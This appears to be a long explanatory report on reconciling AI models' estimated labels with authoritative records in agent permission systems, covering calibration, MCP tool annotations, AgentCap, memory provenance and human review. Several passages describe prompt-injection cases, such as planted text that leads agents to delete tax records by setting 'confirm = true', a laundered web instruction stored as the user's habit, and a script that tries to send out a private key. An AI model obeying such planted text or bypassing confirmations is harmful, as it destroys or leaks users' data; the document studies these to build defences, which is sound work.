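A model's average error rate would matter less if its confidence scores showed which labels to distrust. Meta's classifier gives a confidence score with every label, but Meta treats the raw score only as the model's own estimate of its accuracy. Meta uses human-reviewed labels to check how often labels with a given score are right. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 percent of labels with a score of 90 percent will be correct. Meta advises basing automatic decisions on scores corrected using these checks. It doesn't publish the results, so its account supports testing a model's confidence scores but doesn't show that they are reliable.

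Meta also looks for doubtful labels without using the model's confidence. It removes one piece of evidence at a time and classifies the data again. If removing a single weak piece changes the label, a person reviews the case. A person also reviews rare sensitive categories, even when the model's confidence is moderate, because missing one has serious consequences.

Agreement between models is a weaker sign of accuracy than it appears, because models can make the same mistakes. The six models that Jafarikhah and colleagues tested often did, so a program trained to combine their answers was right only slightly more often than GPT-5 alone on the same entries (79.5 percent compared with 78.6 percent).

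Letting a model leave a value open may help. In Feng and colleagues' tests, models often described a report as incomplete but still gave it a higher severity. In the trial with four reports, the prompt allowed the answer "undetermined". Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, both gave that answer for two metrics on all three reports where the answer depended on how other programs used the flawed code. Four reports are too few to show that models do this reliably. A policy engine can treat "undetermined" like a blank entry in the register.

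### A worked example with two imperfect sources

Even when a host knows both error rates, it can't simply follow the source with the lower one. The numbers in this example are invented.

A company has 10,000 resources, of which 500 are sensitive. Its register correctly marks 450 of these as sensitive and wrongly marks 95 others. A model flags 95 percent of the sensitive resources and 8 percent of the rest. Assume for now that its mistakes have nothing to do with the register's. On average, the resources divide as follows:

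| Register's label | Model's label | Actually sensitive | Actually harmless | Chance of being sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| public | public | 2.5 | 8,652.6 | 0.03% |
| public | sensitive | 47.5 | 752.4 | 5.9% |
| sensitive | public | 22.5 | 87.4 | 20.5% |
| sensitive | sensitive | 427.5 | 7.6 | 98.3% |

When the model flags a resource that the register lists as public, it is right only about one time in 17, even though it catches 95 percent of sensitive resources. The register lists 9,405 harmless resources and only 50 sensitive ones as public. The model wrongly flags 8 percent of the harmless ones, or about 752, and correctly flags 47.5 of the sensitive ones.

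If the company in this example tested the model against its register, the model would appear to catch only 80 percent of sensitive resources, because it flags about 435 of the 545 that the register marks as sensitive. A perfect model would flag 450 of them and appear to catch 83 percent. The company would also count 50 correct flags as false alarms, because the register doesn't mark those resources as sensitive.

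What the host should do depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the chance that a resource is sensitive. Count a needless block as a cost of 1 and a missed sensitive resource as a cost of $k$. Restricting the resource costs $1-p$ on average, because the block is needless only if the resource is harmless. Leaving it open costs $kp$ on average. The host should therefore restrict it when

$$kp > 1-p, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

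The value of $k$ might be high for a customer database and low for a shared folder that many people need every day. Where both sources give the same label, the host should follow it at all three values in this table. Where they differ, the choice changes:

| $k$ | Restrict above | Register public, model sensitive (5.9%) | Register sensitive, model public (20.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | Restrict | Restrict |
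| 10 | 9.1% | Leave open | Restrict |
| 3 | 25.0% | Leave open | Leave open |

At $k=50$, the host restricts a resource if either source marks it as sensitive. The total loss is about 972, compared with 2,595 for following the register alone and 2,010 for following the model alone. The model makes 785 mistakes and the register makes 145, but following the model alone gives a lower loss here because the model misses half as many sensitive resources.

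At $k=10$, following the register's label is always best, so the model doesn't improve any decision. At $k=3$, the host restricts a resource only if both sources mark it as sensitive. This reduces the loss only slightly, from 245 with the register alone to 225.

The rule changes at about $k=3.9$ and $k=15.8$. The host should not follow the model in both kinds of disagreement at any value of $k$, because that would mean restricting resources with a 5.9 percent chance of being sensitive while leaving open those with a 20.5 percent chance. A more accurate model or a less accurate register could reverse the order of these probabilities.

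### When the model has read the register

The calculation assumed that the model's mistakes were independent of the register's. Independence is unlikely if the model reads the register's own text, such as the description someone typed when creating a resource. A misleading description could cause the same wrong label in both the register and the model's output.

Suppose the model repeats 80 percent of the register's mistakes and otherwise performs as before. It now flags only 10 of the 50 sensitive resources that the register lists as public, along with the same 752 harmless ones. The chance that such a flag is right falls from 5.9 to 1.3 percent, which is below the threshold even at $k=50$. When the register lists a resource as sensitive and the model disagrees, the chance that the resource is sensitive rises from 20.5 to 54 percent, so the host should restrict it even at $k=3$. Following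 the register is now the best choice at all three values of $k$, so the model no longer helps even at $k=50$, where it had been most useful.

Plain copying has a different effect. Suppose the model repeats the register's label for a random half of the resources and labels the other half independently. Every disagreement then comes from the independently labeled half, so the chances stay at 5.9 and 20.5 percent. But the model finds only about 24 of the 50 sensitive resources that the register missed, instead of 47 or 48. When both labels are "public", the chance that the resource is sensitive rises to 0.29 percent, ten times what it was without copying.

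Meta hides the existing privacy label from its model to prevent such copying. It also keeps the hidden fields out of its automatically derived rules, so that the label can't reach the model through them. Jafarikhah and colleagues left out each flaw's CVE number for a similar reason. When they included it in a trial, accuracy jumped because the models used the number to retrieve the published scores. But hiding a label or number doesn't help if the model still reads the misleading description that caused the original mistake.

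A real host won't know the chances in advance, but it can have people check a random sample from each combination of labels. In the independent case, checking 200 of the 800 resources that only the model flagged should turn up about 12 sensitive ones. The true share would then probably lie between 3.5 and 10 percent. That whole range is above the 2.0 percent threshold at $k=50$, so the sample is enough to decide there, but not at $k=10$, where the 9.1 percent threshold falls inside the range.

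Mistakes that both sources share are much harder to find. If the model repeats 80 percent of the register's errors, 40 sensitive resources are among the nearly 8,700 that both sources label "public". Reviewing only the disagreements would never find them, and a random check of 200 resources from that group would find about one.

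## Who can write or change a label

Error rates like these measure accidental mistakes. The model in the worked example missed 5 percent of the company's sensitive resources, but that figure is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can influence what the model reads. Such an attacker can pick the database they want and try different wordings until the model labels it "public".

People have a reason to falsify a label only when something depends on it. Nobody gains much by falsifying a sensitivity label that a company uses for an annual inventory. But if an agent may export anything labelled "public", changing a label to "public" is easier than breaking into the database. Labels that were accurate when used for the inventory may therefore become less accurate once they control exports.

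| Source | Who can write the value | Who gains from a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's declaration | The tool's supplier | A supplier whose tool then runs without interrupting users, or an attacker posing as a supplier |
| Model estimate | The model, under the influence of anyone whose text it reads | An attacker who wants a blocked action to go through |
| Record | The owner, anyone else with editing rights, and in effect any agent that drafts entries for approval | Staff who want fewer blocks, or an attacker who can influence the drafting agent |

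Hostile text can change a model's estimate, as it did in Ma and colleagues' tests. An agent that rates its own commands, as in OpenHands, sets the label that determines whether anyone checks them.

### What suppliers declare about their tools

Many agents reach outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A supplier runs a server that offers the tools, and the host's software connects to it as a client. The server can attach annotations, which are short statements about how a tool behaves. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol team describes four that bear on risk:

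| Annotation | Question it answers | Answer to assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes |

The defaults are the most cautious settings, so an annotation can only make a host that follows them less careful. If a supplier declares a tool read-only, the host may drop a confirmation step. Declaring it destructive changes nothing, because the host already treats it as destructive.

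The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The protocol ultimately called them "hints" and let each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July revision, lists no change to annotations, so this is still the position.

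A host may still base a decision on a declaration if there is reason to trust the supplier. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login can skip the confirmation for tools its staff have marked read-only. The company is responsible for those values, so they are close to being records. A host can also show a warning whenever a tool is declared destructive, even if the supplier is unknown, because a false warning only adds a click for the user.

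The post also suggests using annotations as one input among several. For example, a policy engine could block tools that interact with outside parties once a session has accessed private data. This helps only if another signal can expose a false declaration. A hostile supplier would declare that its tool doesn't interact with outside parties, and a rule based on that annotation alone would let the tool run. For a firm guarantee that data can't leave, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox.

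Many tools also lack useful labels. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reported a census of 98,291 tools, of which 65.8 percent had a value for "destructive". But most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes that value irrelevant. It was meaningful for only 12.9 percent of all tools.

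### What happens if hosts believe the declarations

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, paired 269 destructive tools from the official MCP registry with 25 popular open-source applications that run agents, and checked whether a person would have to approve each call. Most of the applications have no approval step by default, and only one, Codex CLI, uses annotations to decide whether to ask. The researchers then estimated what would happen if applications followed MCP's defaults and asked before calling any tool unless its supplier had declared it read-only or non-destructive.

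| Rule | Destructive tools that run without approval | Harmless tools that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|
| The applications' current defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Ask unless the supplier declares the tool safe | 5.4% | 82.6% |

(The figures are shares of all pairs of a tool and an application. The harmless tools are ones that a search program had flagged as possibly destructive.)

The new rule helps mainly because most suppliers declare nothing, so the application prompts the user. The remaining 5.4 percent are destructive tools that their suppliers declare safe. Including the many destructive tools that the search program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6 percent across a wider group of 41 products.

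These suppliers aren't necessarily lying. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, while MCP's annotation distinguishes destroying something from adding something, so a supplier could honestly declare an e-mail tool non-destructive. Yao and colleagues assume that suppliers are honest. The 5.4 percent therefore doesn't measure protection against a hostile supplier, who would declare every tool safe.

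Some tools require evidence of approval in the call itself, such as "confirm = true". The model writes the call, so it can also write the confirmation. Yao and colleagues tested this with an agent whose user wanted to delete an old draft. The list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. When the planted text didn't mention the flag, the models tried to delete the tax records 169 times and succeeded 127 times by setting "confirm = true". They had found the flag in the tool's description and error message. When the planted text included the flag, 172 of 175 attempts succeeded. All five models were low-cost, and one never tried to delete the tax records.

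### A purpose the host doesn't have to believe

A system can use a model's statement without relying on it being true. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires the agent to state a purpose with every tool call. The developer's policy lists the allowed purposes for each tool. In the paper's banking example, the agent may send money to "pay a bill" or "send a payment".

If the purpose is on the list, the policy engine makes several other checks. For example, the agent must already have permission to read the account balance in the same session. If these checks pass, the engine issues a signed token that allows one transfer within 30 seconds, and a gateway checks the token before passing on the call. A model that states a false purpose must still pass every other check, so the stated purpose alone can lead to a refusal but not an approval.

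This would not protect Alice from Eve's planted note, since paying Eve is also "sending a payment". AgentCap therefore checks where the recipient came from. The developer marks the recipient as a sensitive argument and decides which sources can support it. These include Alice's request and chosen fields that the bank fills in itself, but not free text such as a payment note. AgentCap records the values that each source supplies during the task and checks the recipient against them, so no model has to judge whether the note looks suspicious. It rejects Eve's account number if the number appears only in her note, and accepts Bob's if Alice gave it.

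The choice of trusted fields needs care. If Eve delivers her note by sending Alice one cent, the bank's record of who paid will contain Eve's real account number. A policy that trusts this field would then accept Eve as a recipient, even though the field accurately records only who paid Alice, not whom Alice wants to pay.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and a second set of planted-instruction attacks, InjecAgent:

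| Test set and model | Attacks succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks succeeded with it | Fall in task completion without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

In some of the remaining attacks, the attacker only wanted the agent to write a particular reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others exploited gaps in the policy. Either the developer hadn't marked an argument as sensitive, or hostile text arrived through an unlabelled field. The researchers wrote the policies after reading the benchmarks' tools and user tasks, but didn't adjust the policies to the results. A developer who can't read users' requests in advance may leave more gaps and block more legitimate work.

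AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 percent after every refusal. After one refusal, an agent needs 79 uneventful actions to regain 0.8, the level that the banking example requires for sending money. After three refusals in a row, the system locks the agent out. An attacker who only wants to stop Alice's agent from working could therefore plant text that provokes refusals. Even so, a label that attackers can make more cautious is less dangerous than one they can make more permissive.

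### A guess that returns as a record

AgentCap tracks sources only within a session, and Suresh and Gao leave long-term memory to future work. An agent with such memory usually stores a summary of what it read, and the summary can omit the source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with the text "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup". The agent's summary describes this as the user's workflow. In a later task, the agent finds the summary and treats a stranger's suggestion as the user's habit.

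A model can mislabel outside material when it writes a memory, even if there is no sign of an attack. In one test with memories written by a small model, only 8.3 percent of attacks led to a harmful action, but 99 percent of the summaries presented outside material as the user's history or something similarly authoritative. Those summaries would remain in memory for a later task.

Like SAFE-Mem, Xu and colleagues' defence fills in each memory's source and level of trust from the platform's own log. From lowest to highest, the levels are:

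unknown < outside material < trusted tool < user's history < confirmed by the user < system

A claim in a summary can have no more authority than its least trusted source. If sources $o_1, o_2, \dots$ support a claim $q$, then

$$\text{authority}(q) \le \min_i \text{authority}(o_i).$$

Suppose Alice asks her agent to pay the electricity bill every month, and a web page supplies the account number. The agent stores "Alice pays her electricity bill monthly to account 4417". The account number keeps the web page's level, even though the rest of the sentence came from Alice. Before a payment, the system finds the memories that support the account number and takes the lowest level among them. Paying, deleting and sending all require the level "confirmed by the user", so the agent has to ask Alice. Only a confirmation that the platform recorded for the same user, target and kind of action can raise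 the level.

Xu and colleagues turned 726 recorded agent runs into memory tests and added 20 irrelevant memories to each. Of the runs, 629 were attacks and 97 were legitimate actions that the user had confirmed.

| Defence | Attacks succeeded | Confirmed actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Filter for suspicious content | 51.8% | 77.3% |
| Infer the source from the memory's text, strict version | 0% | 0% |
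| Infer the source from the memory's text, permissive version | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Check the stored source | 0% | 99.0% |

The last row mostly follows from the design, because the platform's log correctly identified the source of every attack and contained a confirmation for every legitimate action. The attempts to infer the source are more informative because they show that the summary's wording isn't enough to recover a lost source. The system therefore has to store the source when it first reads the material.

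The researchers also damaged the stored fields. With 20 percent of the sources missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4 percent of confirmed actions went through. False fields did more harm, with 8.8 percent of attacks succeeding when the researchers forged 10 percent of the confirmations and 11.2 percent succeeding when they lowered 10 percent of the risk labels.

### An agent that drafts its own restrictions

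A company may also have an agent fill in its official register and a person approve the entries. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examines this in a system that exporters, carriers and customs offices use to exchange trade documents. An agent reads an exporter's database and proposes a sensitivity class for each field. Public facts such as the country of origin are F0, quantities are F1, and identities such as the consignee (the party receiving the goods) are F2. A separate policy lets the customer's main agent read F0 and F1 fields and its sub-agents read only F0. It also requires the system to remove F2 fields before any agent sees the data.

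Suppose the drafting agent moves "consignee" from F2 to F0. To a reviewer, this looks like a label correction, and the policy's text hasn't changed. But the customer's agents can now read the consignee's name, and the system no longer removes it. The customer benefits from this change and may be able to cause it by getting an instruction into a column name or sample value that the drafting agent reads.

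Lee and Lee tested 90 edits, each against the same 344,512 possible requests. Six changed only a field's class, and all six allowed requests that the system had previously refused. A check that compared the old and new policy texts missed all six because the texts were identical.

Moving a field from F2 to F0 opened access for 80 of the 344,512 requests, and those 80 are the ones an attacker would care about. More than 99.97 percent of the decisions stayed the same, so the change would barely affect a test of overall accuracy.

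The policy check also made errors on changes to the text. Under a literal reading of its conditions, it missed 33 of the 69 text edits that changed access or duties. Under a broader reading, it caught all 69 but also flagged 15 edits that had no effect. The edits were artificial, so the counts don't measure how often such changes occur in practice.

Lee and Lee propose letting the agent suggest a class but not publish it. A central register would hold the classes, and two people would review any change to one. The publishing service would accept only an approval tied to the exact draft, so nobody could alter the draft after approval. They haven't built the register, and their experiment shows only that the system would send the six edits to reviewers. It doesn't test whether the reviewers would notice the problem.

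The reviews also take time. In an earlier set of 380 drafts, most of which were attacks, the share needing human review rose from 36.8 to 71.1 percent when label changes were included. Lee and Lee calculate that the share would rise from 0.5 to 2.8 percent if 99 percent of drafts were harmless and 2 percent of the harmless drafts changed a class.

### Catalogue entries and one-click approval

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) discusses what happens when reviewers approve an agent's entries with a single click. The catalogue then records who approved an entry but not what they checked. If an engineer later traces a false alarm to a mislabelled sensor, they may not be able to find out whether the label came from a model, a reviewer or a bulk import.

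In one design, agents give arguments for and against each possible label and must cite a source for every argument. A program scores each label based on the strengths of the arguments. A reviewer can reject, edit or add arguments before the system saves the label with the highest score. The system stores the arguments, the reviewer's changes and the final label together.

Their example is a temperature sensor named "AHU-1-DISCH-T" in a building's air system. An agent that sees only the name argues for "discharge air", but another cites the manual, which places the sensor where fresh and returning air mix. The scores change as the reviewer works:

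| Stage | Score for "mixed air" |
|---|---|
| Before review | 0.044 |
| After the reviewer rejects an argument based only on the name | 0.821 |
| After the reviewer adds an argument citing the manual | 1.758 |

"Discharge air" scored 0.045 before the review, so it would have won by 0.001. The agents rate the strength of their own arguments, so these scores don't measure how likely a label is to be right. A reviewer can use them to see where the evidence conflicts.

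A corrected label can serve as a precedent for other units of the same model. This saves work but could spread a mistake across many buildings. Akhtar and Freeman propose a "promotion gate" that admits only verified decisions as precedents. If a reviewer withdraws a precedent, the system would flag the decisions that relied on it.

This is still largely a proposal. Akhtar and Freeman's software ran the full process on one invented sensor. The software overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time, so it doesn't yet keep the complete history the design requires. Nobody has built the gate yet or measured whether the process makes labels more accurate.

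### Keeping the history out of the model's reach

Xu and colleagues, Lee and Lee, and Akhtar and Freeman all rely on the same safeguard. The system stores who set a value and on what evidence, and the model can't edit that record. The model can still propose values, which may be wrong, but it can't record its own guess as someone else's statement.

Suppose an agent tidying the company's resource register guesses from the name that "checkout-tmp-2" is test storage, and saves "stage = test". A week later, another agent looks up the volume before deleting it. If the register holds only the value, the guess now looks like a record. With its history, the entry would look like this:

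| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stage | test |
| Set by | register-cleanup agent |
| Evidence | the volume's name |
| Reviewed by | nobody |

The deletion rule can then require a stage value that the volume's owner has reviewed, and escalate this case. In NIST's attribute metadata terms, this value is "derived" and nobody has verified it.

The host has to fill in "set by" and "reviewed by" from its own logs, because an agent that could write these fields could falsely enter the owner's name. Akhtar and Freeman want the database to let programs add entries to the history but not change or delete them. The agent may still describe its evidence, but the host should also log which files the agent opened, because a model can cite a document it never read. If the history is missing, the safe choice is to follow Xu and colleagues' rule and give the value the lowest level of trust.

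### When the approval itself is careless

Suppose the agent proposes stages for 300 volumes, and the engineer responsible for them clicks "approve all" without checking each one. The register will correctly list her as the reviewer of "checkout-tmp-2". Nobody has forged or edited anything, but the value is still a guess from the volume's name. The deletion rule accepts it because the owner is listed as its reviewer.

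The safeguard fails here because it protects a value's history but doesn't ensure that the owner reviewed the value carefully. A rule that checks only whether the owner approved can't distinguish a careless approval from a careful one, and it treats a careless approval of a false value the same as a forged one. Xu and colleagues' test with forged confirmations therefore gives a rough idea of the damage, although they exclude cases where someone tricks a user into giving a real confirmation.

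A more detailed history helps somewhat. If the system records that the engineer approved 300 entries in one click and opened none of the evidence, the deletion rule can treat those entries as unreviewed. It could also require a check that doesn't depend on the name, such as whether any live service has connected to the volume this week. Once someone discovers the mistake, the company can find the other 299 entries and withdraw them together, but that won't restore a volume the agent has already deleted.

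Lee and Lee would also limit how many flagged changes one person may approve per period and publish the length of the queue. This makes hasty approval easier to spot but delays legitimate changes. In their simulation, three approvers who could each handle 20 reviews per period kept up with 200 companies but fell behind with 500, even at the lowest rate of new drafts.

No one knows how well reviewers would do with more time. Lee and Lee point out that the best-known study of whether software reviewers catch hostile changes used people who hadn't consented, and its authors withdrew it. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands. A hostile change that looks like a label correction is probably harder to notice than those commands.

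## What to do when the estimate and the record disagree

Suppose a host's resource register lists the volume "checkout-tmp-2" as production, but a model the host consults estimates that it is test storage. Conversely, a register may still list a volume as test storage after a live service has started using it, while a model that reads the service's configuration may correctly estimate that the volume is production.

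Let $r$ be the register's label and $m$ the model's. Production counts as the higher label because it brings more restrictions. The table shows what five rules do with a request to delete the volume:

| Rule | Formula | Register: production, model: test | Register: test, model: production |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record always wins | $r$ | Block | Allow |
| The stricter label wins | $\max(r, m)$ | Block | Block |
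| The model may raise the label but not lower it | if $m > s$, set $s = m$ | Block | Block, now and later |
| Disagreement goes to a person | if $m = r$, use $r$; otherwise ask | Ask | Ask |
| The estimate stands until someone produces a record | $m$ at first, then $r$ | Allow, unless someone produces the entry first | Block, until someone produces the entry |

(Here $s$ is the label stored with the volume, which starts out equal to $r$.)

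Each of these rules except asking a person sets in advance which label to follow, and so gives a wrong answer whenever that label is wrong.

### The record always wins

ASCEND, a product for controlling AI agents, lets the administrator's record override the agent's estimate. According to OW-KAI Technologies' *Resource Classification Configuration* (2026), an administrator gives each type of resource a sensitivity tier, from "low" to "critical", and a multiplier for the risk score of any action on it. An agent may declare its own estimate of a resource's sensitivity, but the administrator's tier replaces it, so the agent can't downgrade a resource classed as critical.

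The same rule stops the agent from raising a rating. If an administrator has listed a type as "low" and the agent rates a file of that type "critical" because it contains passport numbers, the "low" rating still applies. A host that follows this rule should at least log the discarded warning.

ASCEND's entries also describe types of resource rather than individual ones. A single "database" entry covers both the live customer database and an empty test copy. A model that has inspected a specific database may have better information than the general entry, so the case for trusting ASCEND over the model's estimate is weaker than it would be for a register that lists each volume.

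The rule works differently when a register can record only one of the two possible answers. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each publicly known software flaw a daily score estimating the chance that someone will observe an attack on it in the next 30 days. EPSS is a statistical model, not a language model. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper for NIST (Mell and Spring, 2025), describes it as a machine-learning model trained with several thousand inputs. The matching records are Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) lists, such as the one kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

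FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that publishes EPSS, says that evidence of exploitation "should supersede anything EPSS has to say", and that users can fall back on the score when there is no such evidence.

A KEV list can confirm that attackers have used a flaw, but exploited flaws may be missing from it. In December 2024, CISA's list held 1,228 of about 260,000 known flaws, or 0.5 percent. Mell and Spring cite a study that found evidence of exploitation for 5 percent. CISA limits its list to flaws relevant to government and critical infrastructure, which explains some of the gap. Still, if the 5 percent figure holds, a host that treated every unlisted flaw as unexploited would be wrong about nearly 12,000 of them.

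FIRST also tried giving the model the record of past exploitation as an input. The model learned to give very low scores to flaws with no recorded exploitation, because it treated unknown exploitation as no exploitation. So FIRST left the record out of the model and let users apply it afterwards.

### The stricter label wins

This rule is standard practice when a system combines data. In Microsoft's information-flow system, anything an agent produces gets the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of its sources' labels (their least upper bound). When labels are ordered on a simple scale, this is the highest source label, so a summary of a public page and a confidential memo is confidential, and a result that draws on trusted and untrusted text is untrusted.

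When sources carry lists of permitted readers, the least upper bound of those lists can be stricter than either one. For example, Alex's agent drew on two messages and produced a reply that only Alex could read.

When a reply combines data from two messages, the restrictions on both apply because the reply may contain material from each. But when a model and a register give conflicting labels for one volume, one label is wrong, because the volume is either in production or not. Following the stricter label assumes that a needless block does less harm than a mistaken permission.

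NIST's white paper applies the rule to software flaws. Mell and Spring suggest ranking each flaw by the highest of three values:

$$\text{composite} = \max(\text{EPSS}, \text{KEV}, \text{LEV})$$

KEV is 1 if the flaw is on the list and 0 if it isn't. LEV ("likely exploited vulnerabilities") uses the flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that somebody has already observed an attack. Suppose a flaw has had a score of 5 percent for twelve 30-day periods in a row. If the periods are independent, the chance that nobody observed an attack in any of them is $0.95^{12}$, or 54 percent, so LEV is 46 percent.

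If that flaw is not on the KEV list, the composite is the highest of 0.05, 0 and 0.46, which is 0.46. If it is on the list, the composite is 1. Confirmed exploitation therefore overrides the estimates, but absence from the list never lowers them.

Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV*, an online guide, calls the reasoning behind this composite fundamentally flawed because EPSS forecasts the next 30 days, and attackers may have stopped using a flaw they exploited years ago. FIRST gives the same reason for not raising the scores of exploited flaws to 100 percent. But Mell and Spring say their composite serves the broader goal of fixing flaws that attackers have already exploited as well as those they will exploit soon. The maximum is defensible for that goal, since the chance that at least one of two things is true can't be lower than the chance of either.

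I think the objection still limits the composite's uses. It doesn't forecast next month's attacks, and it gives every flaw on the KEV list a score of 1, so it can't help a company decide which of those to fix first. Mell and Spring also acknowledge that LEV's margin of error is unknown. According to the guide, attacks also come in patterns, so the periods aren't independent.

The dispute arose because the three numbers measure different things. The same can happen with a storage volume. If a model finds customer data on a volume that the register lists as test storage, both may be right. In that case, the host needs a separate rule about customer data, because ranking one source above the other would not account for both facts.

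### The model may raise a label but not lower it

For a single decision, the raise-only rule gives the same verdict as using the stricter label. But using the stricter label means the host stores both values and compares them each time, so the verdict can change when either value does. Under the raise-only rule, a higher estimate replaces the stored label and stays until someone with the authority lowers it.

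Microsoft Purview, which labels files and e-mails, offers this rule as an option. A user can choose a label by hand, or the system can apply one when it detects something like a credit card number or when a trained classifier recognises the content. Microsoft's *Apply sensitivity label automatically* sets out what happens when a new automatic label meets an existing one:

| Existing label | Automatic labelling in Office apps | Automatic policy for stored files and e-mail in transit |
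|---|---|---|
| Manual, lower than the new one | Keep | Keep by default, but administrators can choose to replace it |
| Manual, higher than the new one | Keep | Keep |
| Automatic or default, lower than the new one | Replace, with an exception for some sublabels | Replace |
| Automatic or default, higher than the new one | Keep | Keep |

By default, a label chosen by a person always takes precedence. With the option switched on, the system can raise that label but can't lower it. This order of precedence requires Purview to track how each label was applied. Purview treats a default label like an automatic one, which is sensible because nobody chose it for that file.

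Microsoft (2026) announced the option for files in SharePoint and OneDrive on March 12, with a rollout in mid-April. The same notice introduced policies that remove a label from files that no longer meet the conditions. These policies are an exception to the raise-only pattern, and if the label encrypted the file, removing it also removes the encryption. According to one sentence in Microsoft's documentation, a policy never leaves content unlabelled, but the setup instructions include steps for creating a policy that does. That sentence was probably written before the change.

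Policies can also conflict. If one policy would remove a label and another would apply one, Purview applies the label. If one policy is allowed to replace a manual label and another matching policy is not, the manual label stays. Administrators must run a simulation before they turn a policy on. The simulation tests one policy at a time, so in both cases it shows the removal or replacement going ahead.

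Microsoft 365 hasn't always followed the documented order. An older Microsoft support page, *Known issues with automatically applying or recommending sensitivity labels*, warns that the software might replace a manual label with a higher automatic one when it should not.

False alarms accumulate under a raise-only rule. The model in the invented company flagged 8 percent of harmless resources. If it checked each of them ten times, with an independent 8 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it would wrongly raise the labels of 57 percent. Repeated checks by one model are rarely independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still grow with each check unless the model always gave the same answer.

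Someone has to be able to lower a label and have the change last. Purview's policies run continuously, so if a user restores a lower label, the policy may raise it again. A file can also hold only one sensitivity label, so the automatic label replaces the user's choice in the file. Automatic labelling doesn't change the file's "modified by" field either, so anyone who checks only that field won't know that the label changed. A host avoids these problems if it stores the estimate beside the record instead of overwriting the record.

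### Disagreement goes to a person

In Office apps, administrators can have Purview recommend a label instead of applying it. Users can then accept or dismiss the suggestion. In the desktop version of Word, they can also review the evidence for the estimate by stepping through each passage that triggered it, and delete the sensitive ones. Purview doesn't make the suggestion if the document already has a higher label.

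In Microsoft's information-flow prototype, before an agent posts to a Teams channel in a context that includes untrusted material, the policy fetches the channel's member list and compares it with the people allowed to read the message. If every member is allowed, the message goes out. Otherwise, the system asks the user and names the members who would gain access. This specific question is easier to answer well than a general one about whether the action is safe.

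A host can't ask a person about every disagreement, though. In the invented company, the register and the model disagree on about 910 of 10,000 resources, and only 70 of those are sensitive. Someone would have to answer 13 questions for each sensitive resource, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when one appeared in front of them.

Waiting can make the disagreement easier to resolve. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that sits outside the agent's sandbox and can hold an action while the agent carries on working. In their example, an agent setting up a code repository follows an online guide that tells it to install a script, which runs whenever someone saves a new version. The monitor can't determine whether the script is legitimate, so it puts the script in a temporary copy of the folder. When the agent later saves its work, the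 script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor blocks the attempt, and the reviewer now has good reason to discard the script.

The monitor can also hold a request to an outside service and give the agent a stand-in reply, as long as the agent doesn't need the real one. A request to delete "checkout-tmp-2" could wait until the end of the task, and by then the agent might have read something showing what the volume is for. But holds interfere with the task when later steps depend on the held action. On open-ended tasks, agents that had to continue past one held action retained 90 percent of their utility (the share of user tasks completed), while those that continued past two or more retained 62 percent.

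### The estimate stands until someone produces a record

Some services have no authoritative record to consult. OpenAI doesn't know most ChatGPT users' ages for certain, so it estimates which accounts belong to people under 18 and gives them a version with more safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model considers how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and what age the user has stated. The estimate can override the stated age, which is only the user's own declaration.

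An adult whom the model has placed in the teen version can verify their age by submitting a selfie or, in some cases, an official ID to Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI doesn't receive the selfie or ID, Persona deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account after verification.

This puts the burden of a wrong estimate on the person it describes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults mind the extra click less than being misjudged by a chatbot and having to hand over more personal data to correct the mistake.

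The method also corrects mistakes mainly in one direction, because an adult placed in the teen version has a reason to complain and a 15-year-old placed in the adult version doesn't. OpenAI can still catch some of the misclassified teenagers when an updated prediction moves their accounts to the teen version. But if it judged its model by the number of successful appeals, it would count only the misclassified adults.

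The "record" that ends the estimates may itself be an estimate. Persona sends OpenAI either a date of birth or an age prediction. The prediction presumably comes from the user's face, since a selfie contains no date of birth. Under NIST's attribute metadata, that value is "derived" rather than "authoritative". It may still be an improvement, because a face provides different evidence from chat habits.

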